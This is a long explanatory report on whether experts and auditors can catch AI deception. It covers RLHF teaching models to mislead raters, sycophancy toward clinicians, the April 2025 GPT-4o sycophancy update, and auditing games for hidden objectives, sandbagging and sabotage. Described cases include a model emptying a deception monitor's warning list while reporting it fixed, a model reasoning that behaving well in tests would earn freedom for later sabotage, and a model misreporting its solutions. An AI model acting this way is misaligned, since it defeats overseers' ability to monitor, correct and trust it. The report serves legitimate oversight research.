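It isn't obvious whether experts would do better or worse against deception than they do against honest error.

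One reason to expect experts to do worse against deliberate deception is that a model's honest errors aren't chosen to be convincing. CORA's wrong answers only sometimes came with passages that seemed to support them, and only by accident. A model trying to mislead a physician could choose claims for which it had a plausible citation. If the physicians in the dermatology study had responded to every wrong answer as they did to those that looked supported, they would have kept their correct answers about 35% of the time instead of 65%. This assumes that the citations were what changed their minds.

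A deceptive model could also be accurate about everything except the points it lies about. Honest errors are sometimes easier to notice, because a model that gets an obscure point wrong may also get a familiar one wrong, which puts the reader on guard. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and a model that lies only when it has something to gain would build the same kind of trust.

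A hospital that measured only whether physicians were more accurate on average with such a model could miss a good deal of deception. In the dermatology study, physicians' accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points when CORA was right and fell by about 18 when it was wrong. At those rates, CORA would have to be wrong more than about 47% of the time before its advice lowered their average accuracy.

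Deception could also be concentrated on subjects where the expert is weak, although honest errors already are to some extent. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that a clinician and a model can catch each other's mistakes only if they tend to fail on different cases. They propose comparing how often both are wrong with how often this would happen if their errors were independent:

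expected share of cases with both wrong = clinician's error rate × model's error rate

In the dermatology study, the physicians alone were wrong in 29.2% of decisions and CORA in 12.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 of the 736 decisions. They were both wrong in 44, or 1.6 times as many. In a worked example, Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if this ratio is above 1.2. Such overlap usually occurs because some questions are hard for everyone. In the 1980s, 27 independently written versions of a program also failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

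Sycophancy would add to this overlap, because a sycophantic model is wrong precisely when the physician is, which leaves the physician no disagreement to notice. This is worrying because none of the 44 decisions in which both started out wrong ended with a right answer. Training that rewards models for human approval may make the problem worse.

There are also reasons to think that experts would do better against deception. A model can lie only about things it has the right information on, and for medical facts that information usually comes from published work that a physician can also find. An honest error is more likely where the literature is thin or contradictory, and there the physician has less to check it against. (This doesn't apply to facts about the model's own work, such as whether it really ran a test.)

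A lie may also contradict something else the model produces. Using the method of the MASK benchmark, a physician could open a new conversation, ask about the supplement without mentioning the enthusiastic patient, and compare the answers. The physicians in the dermatology experiment could not question CORA, and the teachers saw only a mark, so these experiments did not test one of the main ways an expert might expose a lie.

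An AI model's argument for a false claim must contain a false premise or a gap in the reasoning. An expert may recognise a false premise or look it up. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations for false headlines were less convincing when the conclusion didn't follow from the explanation.

But medical advice seldom consists of strict proofs, so gaps in it are normal. If a model recommends the supplement after describing the favourable trials accurately and omitting the others, knowing about the omitted trials will help a physician more than skill in logic.

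These advantages depend on the expert looking for a problem, and the experiments give little reason to expect experts to do so in routine work. Teachers failed to correct marks that they could have fixed with simple addition. Heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of an X-ray did little to protect clinicians from biased advice. The physicians in Pakistan had other medical resources available and still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. If experts overlook evidence like this when nobody is hiding it, they will probably do worse against a model that selects what to show them.

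The results for honest error are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well experts catch errors in everyday reading. They may understate how well an expert would do with an existing reason for suspicion and an afternoon to spend on one answer, because hardly any participants had both. The dermatology physicians, for example, had about 20 to 30 minutes for all 16 questions.

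## What happens when models are trained on the approval of their judges

CORA's errors looked convincing only by accident, but developers who train a chatbot on people's ratings select its answers for their effect on readers. If raters sometimes approve convincing mistakes, the training can make such mistakes more common.

The usual way to train a model on people's approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a sample of the model's answers. Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers build a second program, the reward model, that predicts how people would rate an answer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

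*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities in this process. True quality is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. The human rating is what a person gives the answer, usually in a few minutes. The learned reward is the reward model's estimate of that rating, and it is the only one that training directly increases.

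Suppose that raters with three minutes per answer approve the following shares of a model's answers to medical questions.

| | Hesitant answer | Assured answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong | 30% | 70% |

The raters approve 70% of assured wrong answers, whose true quality is zero, but only 60% of hesitant right ones. They therefore have a 30% hit rate for the assured wrong answers and a 40% false alarm rate for the hesitant right ones. A reward model that imitates these raters perfectly will have the same preference for assurance, so better imitation wouldn't help. This preference is realistic, since readers also tend to prefer deceptive answers that a model asserts firmly.

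Answers that are both correct and confident still get the highest rating, so a model gains by giving the right answer when it can find it. When it can't, it can raise its rating only by sounding more confident, which takes the rating from 30% to 70%. Training on approval therefore rewards misleading people most on questions the model can't answer. The result would count as deception under Park's definition, even if nobody intended it.

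Expert raters catch more errors, but training on their ratings mainly removes the kinds they catch, so they miss a larger share of those that remain. Suppose an expert catches 80% of wrong doses and 20% of misleading omissions, and a model makes 50 errors of each kind. The expert catches 50 of the 100. If training reduces the wrong doses to five and leaves the omissions unchanged, the expert catches only 14 of the remaining 55, and the hit rate falls from 50% to 25%. Errors caught fall by 72% while total errors fall by only 45%, so the model seems to have improved much more than it has.

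### Readers and programmers who approved more wrong answers

To see whether this happens with real people, Wen and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. In the first task, 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could consult the passage, and the model argued for one of the answers. In the second task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. All had experience with the programming language, and they could run the program on their own tests.

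The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model that imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages or one that imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to imitate, so they rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests in a standard set. This resembled the way students checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between the reward and the students' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

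| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but the share of their answers that readers approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, readers ended up judging answers less accurately than chance.

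The judges put in at least as much effort after the training as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the answers had become harder to judge. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. The programming model's code became harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their tests. Its wrong programs typically failed the first test before training, but afterwards some passed every test a student wrote.

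Running the code became a less reliable check because training had rewarded programs that passed the kind of test people write. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true quality instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Stories the model could not read

These results appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2025, and other researchers cited them as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the reading experiment and noticed that their trained models almost always answered "A" or almost always answered "B".

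A possible reason was in the code, which cut off each story after 482 tokens (words or parts of words) during training, although the passages averaged about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened versions lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward arguments only for how convincing they sounded. The code also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

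The model was therefore mostly confined to the bottom row of the approval table, where it could get a higher rating only by sounding surer. Chandna and colleagues fixed one of the three set-ups, the reading task with Chatbot Arena preferences. They gave both the model and the reward model the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The learned reward and true quality now increased together.

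The shortened stories don't explain the whole difference. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original effect may also have depended on the older model or on the lack of a reasoning step. They didn't have enough computing power to find out which. They also didn't repeat the study with human judges, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors would be.

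The first author of the original paper told the critics that the information was missing by design, because human judges in earlier work hadn't had all of it either. The team also argues that people with only a few minutes can't check a long article, and that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts in training. It maintains that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepts that others may draw the line between intended and unintended behaviour differently.

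Their argument is somewhat convincing for the reward model, which stands in for a hurried person. It is less convincing for the model that had to answer, since no reward can teach a model to answer correctly from a story it hasn't seen. The paper also described its methods as standard practice and didn't mention the shortened stories.

The measurements of human judgment are still valid. People approved more wrong answers from the trained models, even when they could consult the passage or run the code. This shows that a model can learn to get past such checks if its training rewards it for convincing people on questions it can't answer. The measurements don't establish how often ordinary training has this effect, or how well experts with years of practice would have done. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial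 products trained on users' feedback.

### Approval through agreement

A model can also win approval by agreeing with a rater's mistake. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an influential early study of this behaviour, known as sycophancy, in 2023. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports their finding that people's ratings can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. The 2023 study's tests, which later researchers have reused, check whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user questions it, and whether it judges the same work more kindly when the user claims to have written it.

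Naveed and Fain had 398 people either discuss contested policies with a version of GPT-5.4-mini or get its feedback on their emails. In separate tests, the researchers repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. A version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. But participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one, so they seem to have disliked disagreement more than they enjoyed extra flattery. (They may have seen few factual errors, since they were discussing opinions and emails.)

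Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy distorts people's judgment. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) cites work in which highly sycophantic help made people rely more on wrong advice, often without noticing the problem.

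Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, then let some of them talk to an AI model. The model raised 63% more arguments for people's leanings than against them. Even so, the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a correct answer, the conversations improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the outcome, 82.3% expected people to move further apart.

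Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from a model and discount it, but still learn from the facts it supplies. When the researchers made the model more sycophantic than usual, it brought people together less. The more worrying experiments often used models specially prompted to be sycophantic, which may explain their results. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that ordinary models had no effect in the study of political attitudes.

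### A second opinion that repeats the first

Physicians who consult a model often begin by telling it what they think. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 61 published case records and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model suggested diagnoses from the case alone, and again after reading a clinician's reasoning, with an instruction to do its own analysis.

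When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than they did without the list. When the list lacked it, their rate fell by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall on its high reasoning setting. The clinician who missed the diagnosis also proposed next steps that expert raters thought could kill the patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%.

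Lopez and colleagues argue that clinicians will find this influence hard to detect because the model repeats their own ideas in what looks like independent analysis. No published trial seems to have tested whether physicians notice when a model defers to them.

The way experts catch errors suggests that they will often miss them. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, from MIT, reports that clinicians resisted wrong AI explanations because they already had a diagnosis in mind and checked the explanation against their training, while non-experts used the explanations to form an opinion. But an answer that repeats the clinician's own diagnosis will pass this check even if the diagnosis is wrong.

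How much the model's agreement is worth depends on how often it would have agreed with a wrong diagnosis:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(model agrees | diagnosis right) / P(model agrees | diagnosis wrong)

Suppose a physician is 80% sure of a diagnosis, which is odds of 4 to 1. A model that works independently might agree with 85% of right diagnoses and 10% of wrong ones. Its agreement multiplies the odds by 8.5, which justifies 97% confidence. A sycophantic model might agree with 95% of right diagnoses and 80% of wrong ones. Its agreement multiplies the odds by about 1.2, which justifies 83% confidence. If a model would agree with any diagnosis, the physician should stay at 80%.

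The two models' replies could be identical, so the physician can't tell from a reply how confident to be. A physician who mistakes the sycophantic model for an independent one will be far too confident. The sycophantic model also objects to only 20% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 90% for the independent model.

### Deference to claimed expertise

Experts would be at a disadvantage to other users if models agreed more readily with people who claim expertise. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open-weight models. After a model answered a medical question correctly, a simulated user contradicted it with a false claim. The models gave in to 9.01% of challenges from self-described physicians, 8.15% from medical students, 5.77% from nurses and 5.05% from laypeople. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were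 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson.

The models varied widely. A version of DeepSeek-R1 gave in to 20.81% of the physicians' challenges and 9.78% of the laypeople's, while GPT-OSS-120B gave in to at most 0.5% of either. Users who backed their challenge with fabricated sources succeeded less often than those who offered no evidence. In their written reasoning, the models examined such evidence more closely once they had given an answer.

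Other tests have had mixed results. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reports that in EchoBench, which uses medical images, models were most likely to accept a wrong answer when the user claimed to be a senior physician. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that users' stated expertise changed how often each model agreed with them by at most 4.4%. However, those users described themselves only as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which may influence models less than a medical qualification does.

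Models also defer to experts who aren't taking part in the conversation. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models the same wrong hint and attributed it to different people. The hint misled the models most when it was attributed to a board-certified physician and least when it was attributed to a first-year medical student. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that most of their eight models followed a wrong answer more often when it came from a "verified source" than when it came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert.

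Sycophantic models may not simply be trying to please the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told four recent models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false belief changed the answers by about as much in both cases. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. If so, some sycophancy is closer to gullibility than to flattery, which weakens the case for calling it deception.

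Uncertainty also affects how often models change their answers. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how stable models' answers were by asking the same questions many times, then suggested a different answer. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when its earlier answers had all agreed and 21.9% when they had varied. But *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models gave way more easily on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases, so a physician can't assume that a model will keep its answer when the correct one is clear.

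Developers can't remove this deference without also making the model reject some good corrections. In one comparison by Shapira and colleagues, half of the suggestions corrected a mistake the model had made and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Since half of the suggestions were right, Opus 5 must have rejected many good corrections. Guo and colleagues recommend that an AI assistant for physicians stay open to correction and that a tool for patients hold its position more firmly. This makes sense if the physician is supposed to correct the model, but a hospital that also wants the model to catch physicians' mistakes needs one that will disagree with physicians.

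### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, although some of its testers had misgivings. The update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains how the release happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believes this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

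Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to the model, as they do before every launch. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. Despite these impressions, OpenAI released the model because the numbers were favourable.

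By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later wrote that the launch was the wrong decision and that the testers had noticed something its other measurements missed.

The testers were right to be uneasy, and they had some of what Kahneman and Klein think reliable intuition requires. They had spent a lot of time with earlier models and knew how OpenAI wanted a model to behave. But they specialised in model behaviour, and a physician who asked the new version about a drug might have noticed only that it was friendly. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so this one success can't show how much weight such a feeling deserves.

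The users' approval deserved less weight than it got. The training had rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, and the user trial relied partly on the same ratings, so a good result was likely whether the update had made the model more helpful or only more agreeable. The testers were asking whether the model behaved as it should, which the ratings didn't measure. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behaviour problems even if the only evidence is qualitative and users like the new version.

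## How specialist teams fare when they investigate a suspect model

OpenAI's model designers judged the GPT-4o update mostly by talking to it. Specialists can investigate a model much more thoroughly if they have days to work, software that runs thousands of tests, and access to the model's training data and internal activity. Researchers call a systematic search for undesired goals or hidden behaviour an alignment audit.

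Researchers test auditors with blind auditing games, because in an audit of an ordinary model nobody knows what the auditors should have found. One team prepares one or more models with a hidden behaviour, and a second team investigates without knowing the answer. The organisers then compare the second team's conclusions with the truth. These games resemble the studies that hid actors among real patients.

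### Three auditing games

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic describes a game in which four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models. Samuel Marks and his colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, and taught the model that these errors were real. They trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it exploited the other five too, which suggests that it was pursuing high scores rather than repeating 47 separate habits. When asked why it had added chocolate to sushi, it replied vaguely that chocolate gave the dish more depth.

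Each team first explored the model freely. Anthropic then showed the teams one of the odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams answered correctly, and all three had found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' supposed errors. One researcher on the best team found it in 90 minutes. The fourth team failed. It had neither the training data nor the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns a question into an answer.

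Anthropic calls access to the training data crucial, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have failed for other reasons. Even if all four teams had worked under the same conditions, three successes in four would be compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. It adds that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that fully explains what is wrong.

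The best team found the documents with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model. Anthropic later found the same documents just as easily with an ordinary search for text about worrying AI behaviour, which weakened the initial impression that the tool could extract knowledge the model did not reveal. The tool was more useful for explaining a particular answer. When Anthropic searched the data with a chocolate omelette recipe, it found only more recipes, whereas the tool also pointed to the errors of reward models.

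In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set investigators a harder task. They had to decide whether anything was wrong with a model at all, whereas Anthropic's teams could assume that something was wrong and had to find out what. The investigators received five models and each model's results on several capability tests. Two of the models were sandbagging, or hiding some of their ability, and three were harmless. Two of the harmless ones had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

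The three or four investigators had 160 person-hours. They read the models' answers, questioned the models and looked for signs of deception in their internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbaggers, and wrote that they were confident that the remaining model, the other sandbagger, was the only one that should be deployed.

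The investigators' one success was partly luck. They correctly suspected that this model was sandbagging on a set of hacking exercises, putting the probability at 75%, but they put it at 92% for a reasoning test on which the model wasn't sandbagging.

In a second phase, the investigators had 80 more hours and could also train the models. If a model is hiding an ability, a little training on correct answers should bring it back, while a model that never had the ability should improve less. The training exposed the sandbagger they had wanted to deploy and made them less suspicious of one harmless model. But they also lowered their estimate of the probability that the sandbagger they had caught earlier was sandbagging, from 93% to 49%, and so missed it. They classified two of the five models correctly, the same number as if they had flagged every model and one fewer than if they had flagged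 none.

The researchers ran out of time before they could train every model on every test. Later analysis indicates that the missing runs would probably have corrected two of their three remaining mistakes. But they knew the answers by then, so this is weak evidence of what they would have concluded during the game.

AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that training is better at removing sandbagging than detecting it. Training on a single correct example restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it also improved some that weren't sandbagging. A developer could therefore train all its models this way without knowing which were sandbagging. AISI still wants to identify them because a model that sandbags may deceive people in other ways.

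An investigator did far better in a third game, in which the models did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a short version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones. An AI agent put the models through simulated situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts, and wrote a report on each model. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

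Bowman got all five right. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Some of the evidence was blatant. One saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored other models for deception. It emptied the program's list of warning signs, which left it unable to detect anything, and reported that the program was fixed.

The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually recognised the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its summaries left this out, and there were too few such transcripts to raise the averages much. Suppose an audit produces 2,000 transcripts, each scored from 1 to 10 for bad behaviour. If 20 of them score 10 and the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.07, which looks normal. But someone who reads the 20 highest-scoring transcripts will find sabotage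 in all or most of them. Bowman found most of his evidence this way.

### Why the results differed

| | Hidden-objective game | Sandbagging game | Sabotage game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One, with a hidden objective | Two sandbagging, three harmless | Three saboteurs, two harmless |
| Did the models conceal the behaviour? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Investigators' access | Weights and training data for three teams, neither for the fourth | Weights throughout, permission to train the models in the second phase | An AI agent's reports and transcripts, including the models' private reasoning |
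| Result | Three of four teams right | One of five models right, then two of five | Five of five models right |

The games differed in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Concealment probably mattered a great deal. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that sabotage only by doing slightly worse work to be much harder to catch, because each flaw would look like an honest mistake. Auditors might then have to compare average performance over many tasks, which the researchers have not seen their AI agents do effectively.

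Odd but harmless models made deceptive ones harder to identify in both games that included them. AISI's investigators mistook odd habits for signs of sandbagging. In the sabotage game, even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, and one gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. If the harmless models had behaved as well as the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent's average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs without Bowman's help. The hidden-objective game had no harmless models, so we can't tell from it how often the three successful teams would have wrongly accused one.

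The investigators also differed in how well their confidence matched the truth. A common measure of this is the Brier score:

*B* = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability that a model is guilty, *o* is 1 if it is guilty and 0 if it isn't, and *n* is the number of models. A perfect judge scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. AISI's investigators scored 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, both worse than saying 50% for every model. Bowman scored at most 0.10. Like Oskamp's psychologists, AISI's investigators had become very sure of mostly wrong conclusions after studying a lot of material.

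These results come from very few models. Someone who tossed a coin for each of five models would get at most one right about 19% of the time, so AISI's first result doesn't show that its specialists were worse than chance. They would get all five right about 3% of the time, so Bowman's perfect score is unlikely to be luck, especially since he also had transcripts of the sabotage.

### Audits that software can repeat

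People can't replay an auditing game to enlarge the sample, because they already know the answers, but software can start every investigation afresh. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this in *AuditBench* to measure auditing on a much larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. AISI's first phase took 32 person-hours per model, and at that pace one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 186 years to complete as many investigations.

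When the agent could only talk to a model and set its instructions, it identified the hidden behaviour about 37% of the time. The two best tools, in which another AI model supplied varied test prompts, raised this to more than 50%. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped less overall, although one of them raised the success rate from zero to 88% for some models that opposed AI regulation.

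The scoring behind these figures was lenient in one respect, because the agent could name up to ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any of them was right. AuditBench also can't measure false alarms, the most common mistake in AISI's game, because all 56 models had something to find.

The agent reliably found behaviours that show up in almost every answer, such as flattery, but often missed those that appear only in certain circumstances. One model enthusiastically praised anyone who seemed to be an Anthropic researcher and treated everyone else normally. An auditor who never mentions Anthropic could talk to this model at length without noticing anything wrong.

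The evidence that concealment makes auditing harder is also better in AuditBench than in the three games. The paper, *AuditBench* (2026), argues that models which confess freely are poor test cases because anyone can catch them. Sheshadri and colleagues made several versions of each model, some more resistant to confessing than others. The agent had substantially more difficulty with the more resistant versions, even though it was looking for the same behaviour.

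Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and checked whether its output was enough to identify the hidden behaviour. Often it was, yet the agent did no better with the tool than without it. The agent might use a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, or follow a false lead. Sometimes it saw the behaviour and dismissed it as incidental.

In the games, too, AISI's investigators had results from the models' internal activity that would have somewhat improved their verdicts, but they didn't trust the method enough to rely on it. Anthropic's agent recognised acts of sabotage but left them out of its summary. A tool may therefore help an auditor less than its accuracy in isolated tests suggests, because the auditor has to decide when to trust it.

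### Models that recognise a test

Auditors can also miss bad behaviour because a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. One of Treutlein's saboteurs considered doing this deliberately when a supposed employee pressed it to release another model without permission. In its private reasoning, it noted that if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to commit sabotage later. It then refused, correctly explaining that the employee had no authority to order the release. Someone who read only the reply would have thought the model was behaving well.

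Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Some of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. According to the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reports test awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5).

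For these figures, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher is supposed to mean that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. cheema objects that the system card contains little or nothing about how the choices changed. A model might behave better than usual in a test, or worse if it takes the scenario for fiction and plays along, as Gemini seemed to do when it played a secret service agent.

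peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in one task that tempts models to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Without that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, and with it, 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly reacted (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and a sentence that openly announces a test is an extreme case.

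If the effect is general, it could determine whether an audit finds a rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations, and a fifth as often when it recognises a test. In an audit of 500 conversations, it will misbehave about five times if it recognises none of them as tests. If it recognises all of them, it will misbehave about once, and there is a 37% chance that it won't misbehave at all.

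peralice also describes nearly missing a deception. In most of the test environments, Fable 5.2 appeared almost never to cheat. An automated grader had marked a few runs as cheating, but after skimming them and reading what the model said about its work, peralice suspected a bug in the grader. On closer inspection, the model had misreported its solutions. It claimed to have used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference was large enough to matter. peralice was looking for cheating, knew the tasks and had a warning about these particular runs, yet still believed the model at first. Comparing its claims with the code exposed the deception.

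### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. AISI notes that its more promising methods need deeper access than outsiders often get. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can cause serious harm inside a company long before release, and that the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo lists models' awareness of being tested as another reason final tests are not enough.

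In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees can use the company's internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain kinds of sensitive information and decides what counts as sensitive. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, cautions that evaluators need expertise in the systems they assess as well as access, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

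METR is free to disagree with Anthropic and has already done so. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where important evidence was missing, but it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, not about deception, but an audit for deception could also require readers to trust the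 experts' verdict without seeing important evidence.

In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether models try to do so in tests or in use at the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

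*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for two of the others. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the evaluators, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise.

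Even with this limited access, Apollo Research will see relevant training data and Transluce will see models' raw chains of thought, both of which helped investigators in the auditing games. But the organisers of the games knew the right answer and could check investigators' conclusions against it. Nobody will be able to do that if, for example, Apollo Research concludes that OpenAI's models have never tried to subvert control.

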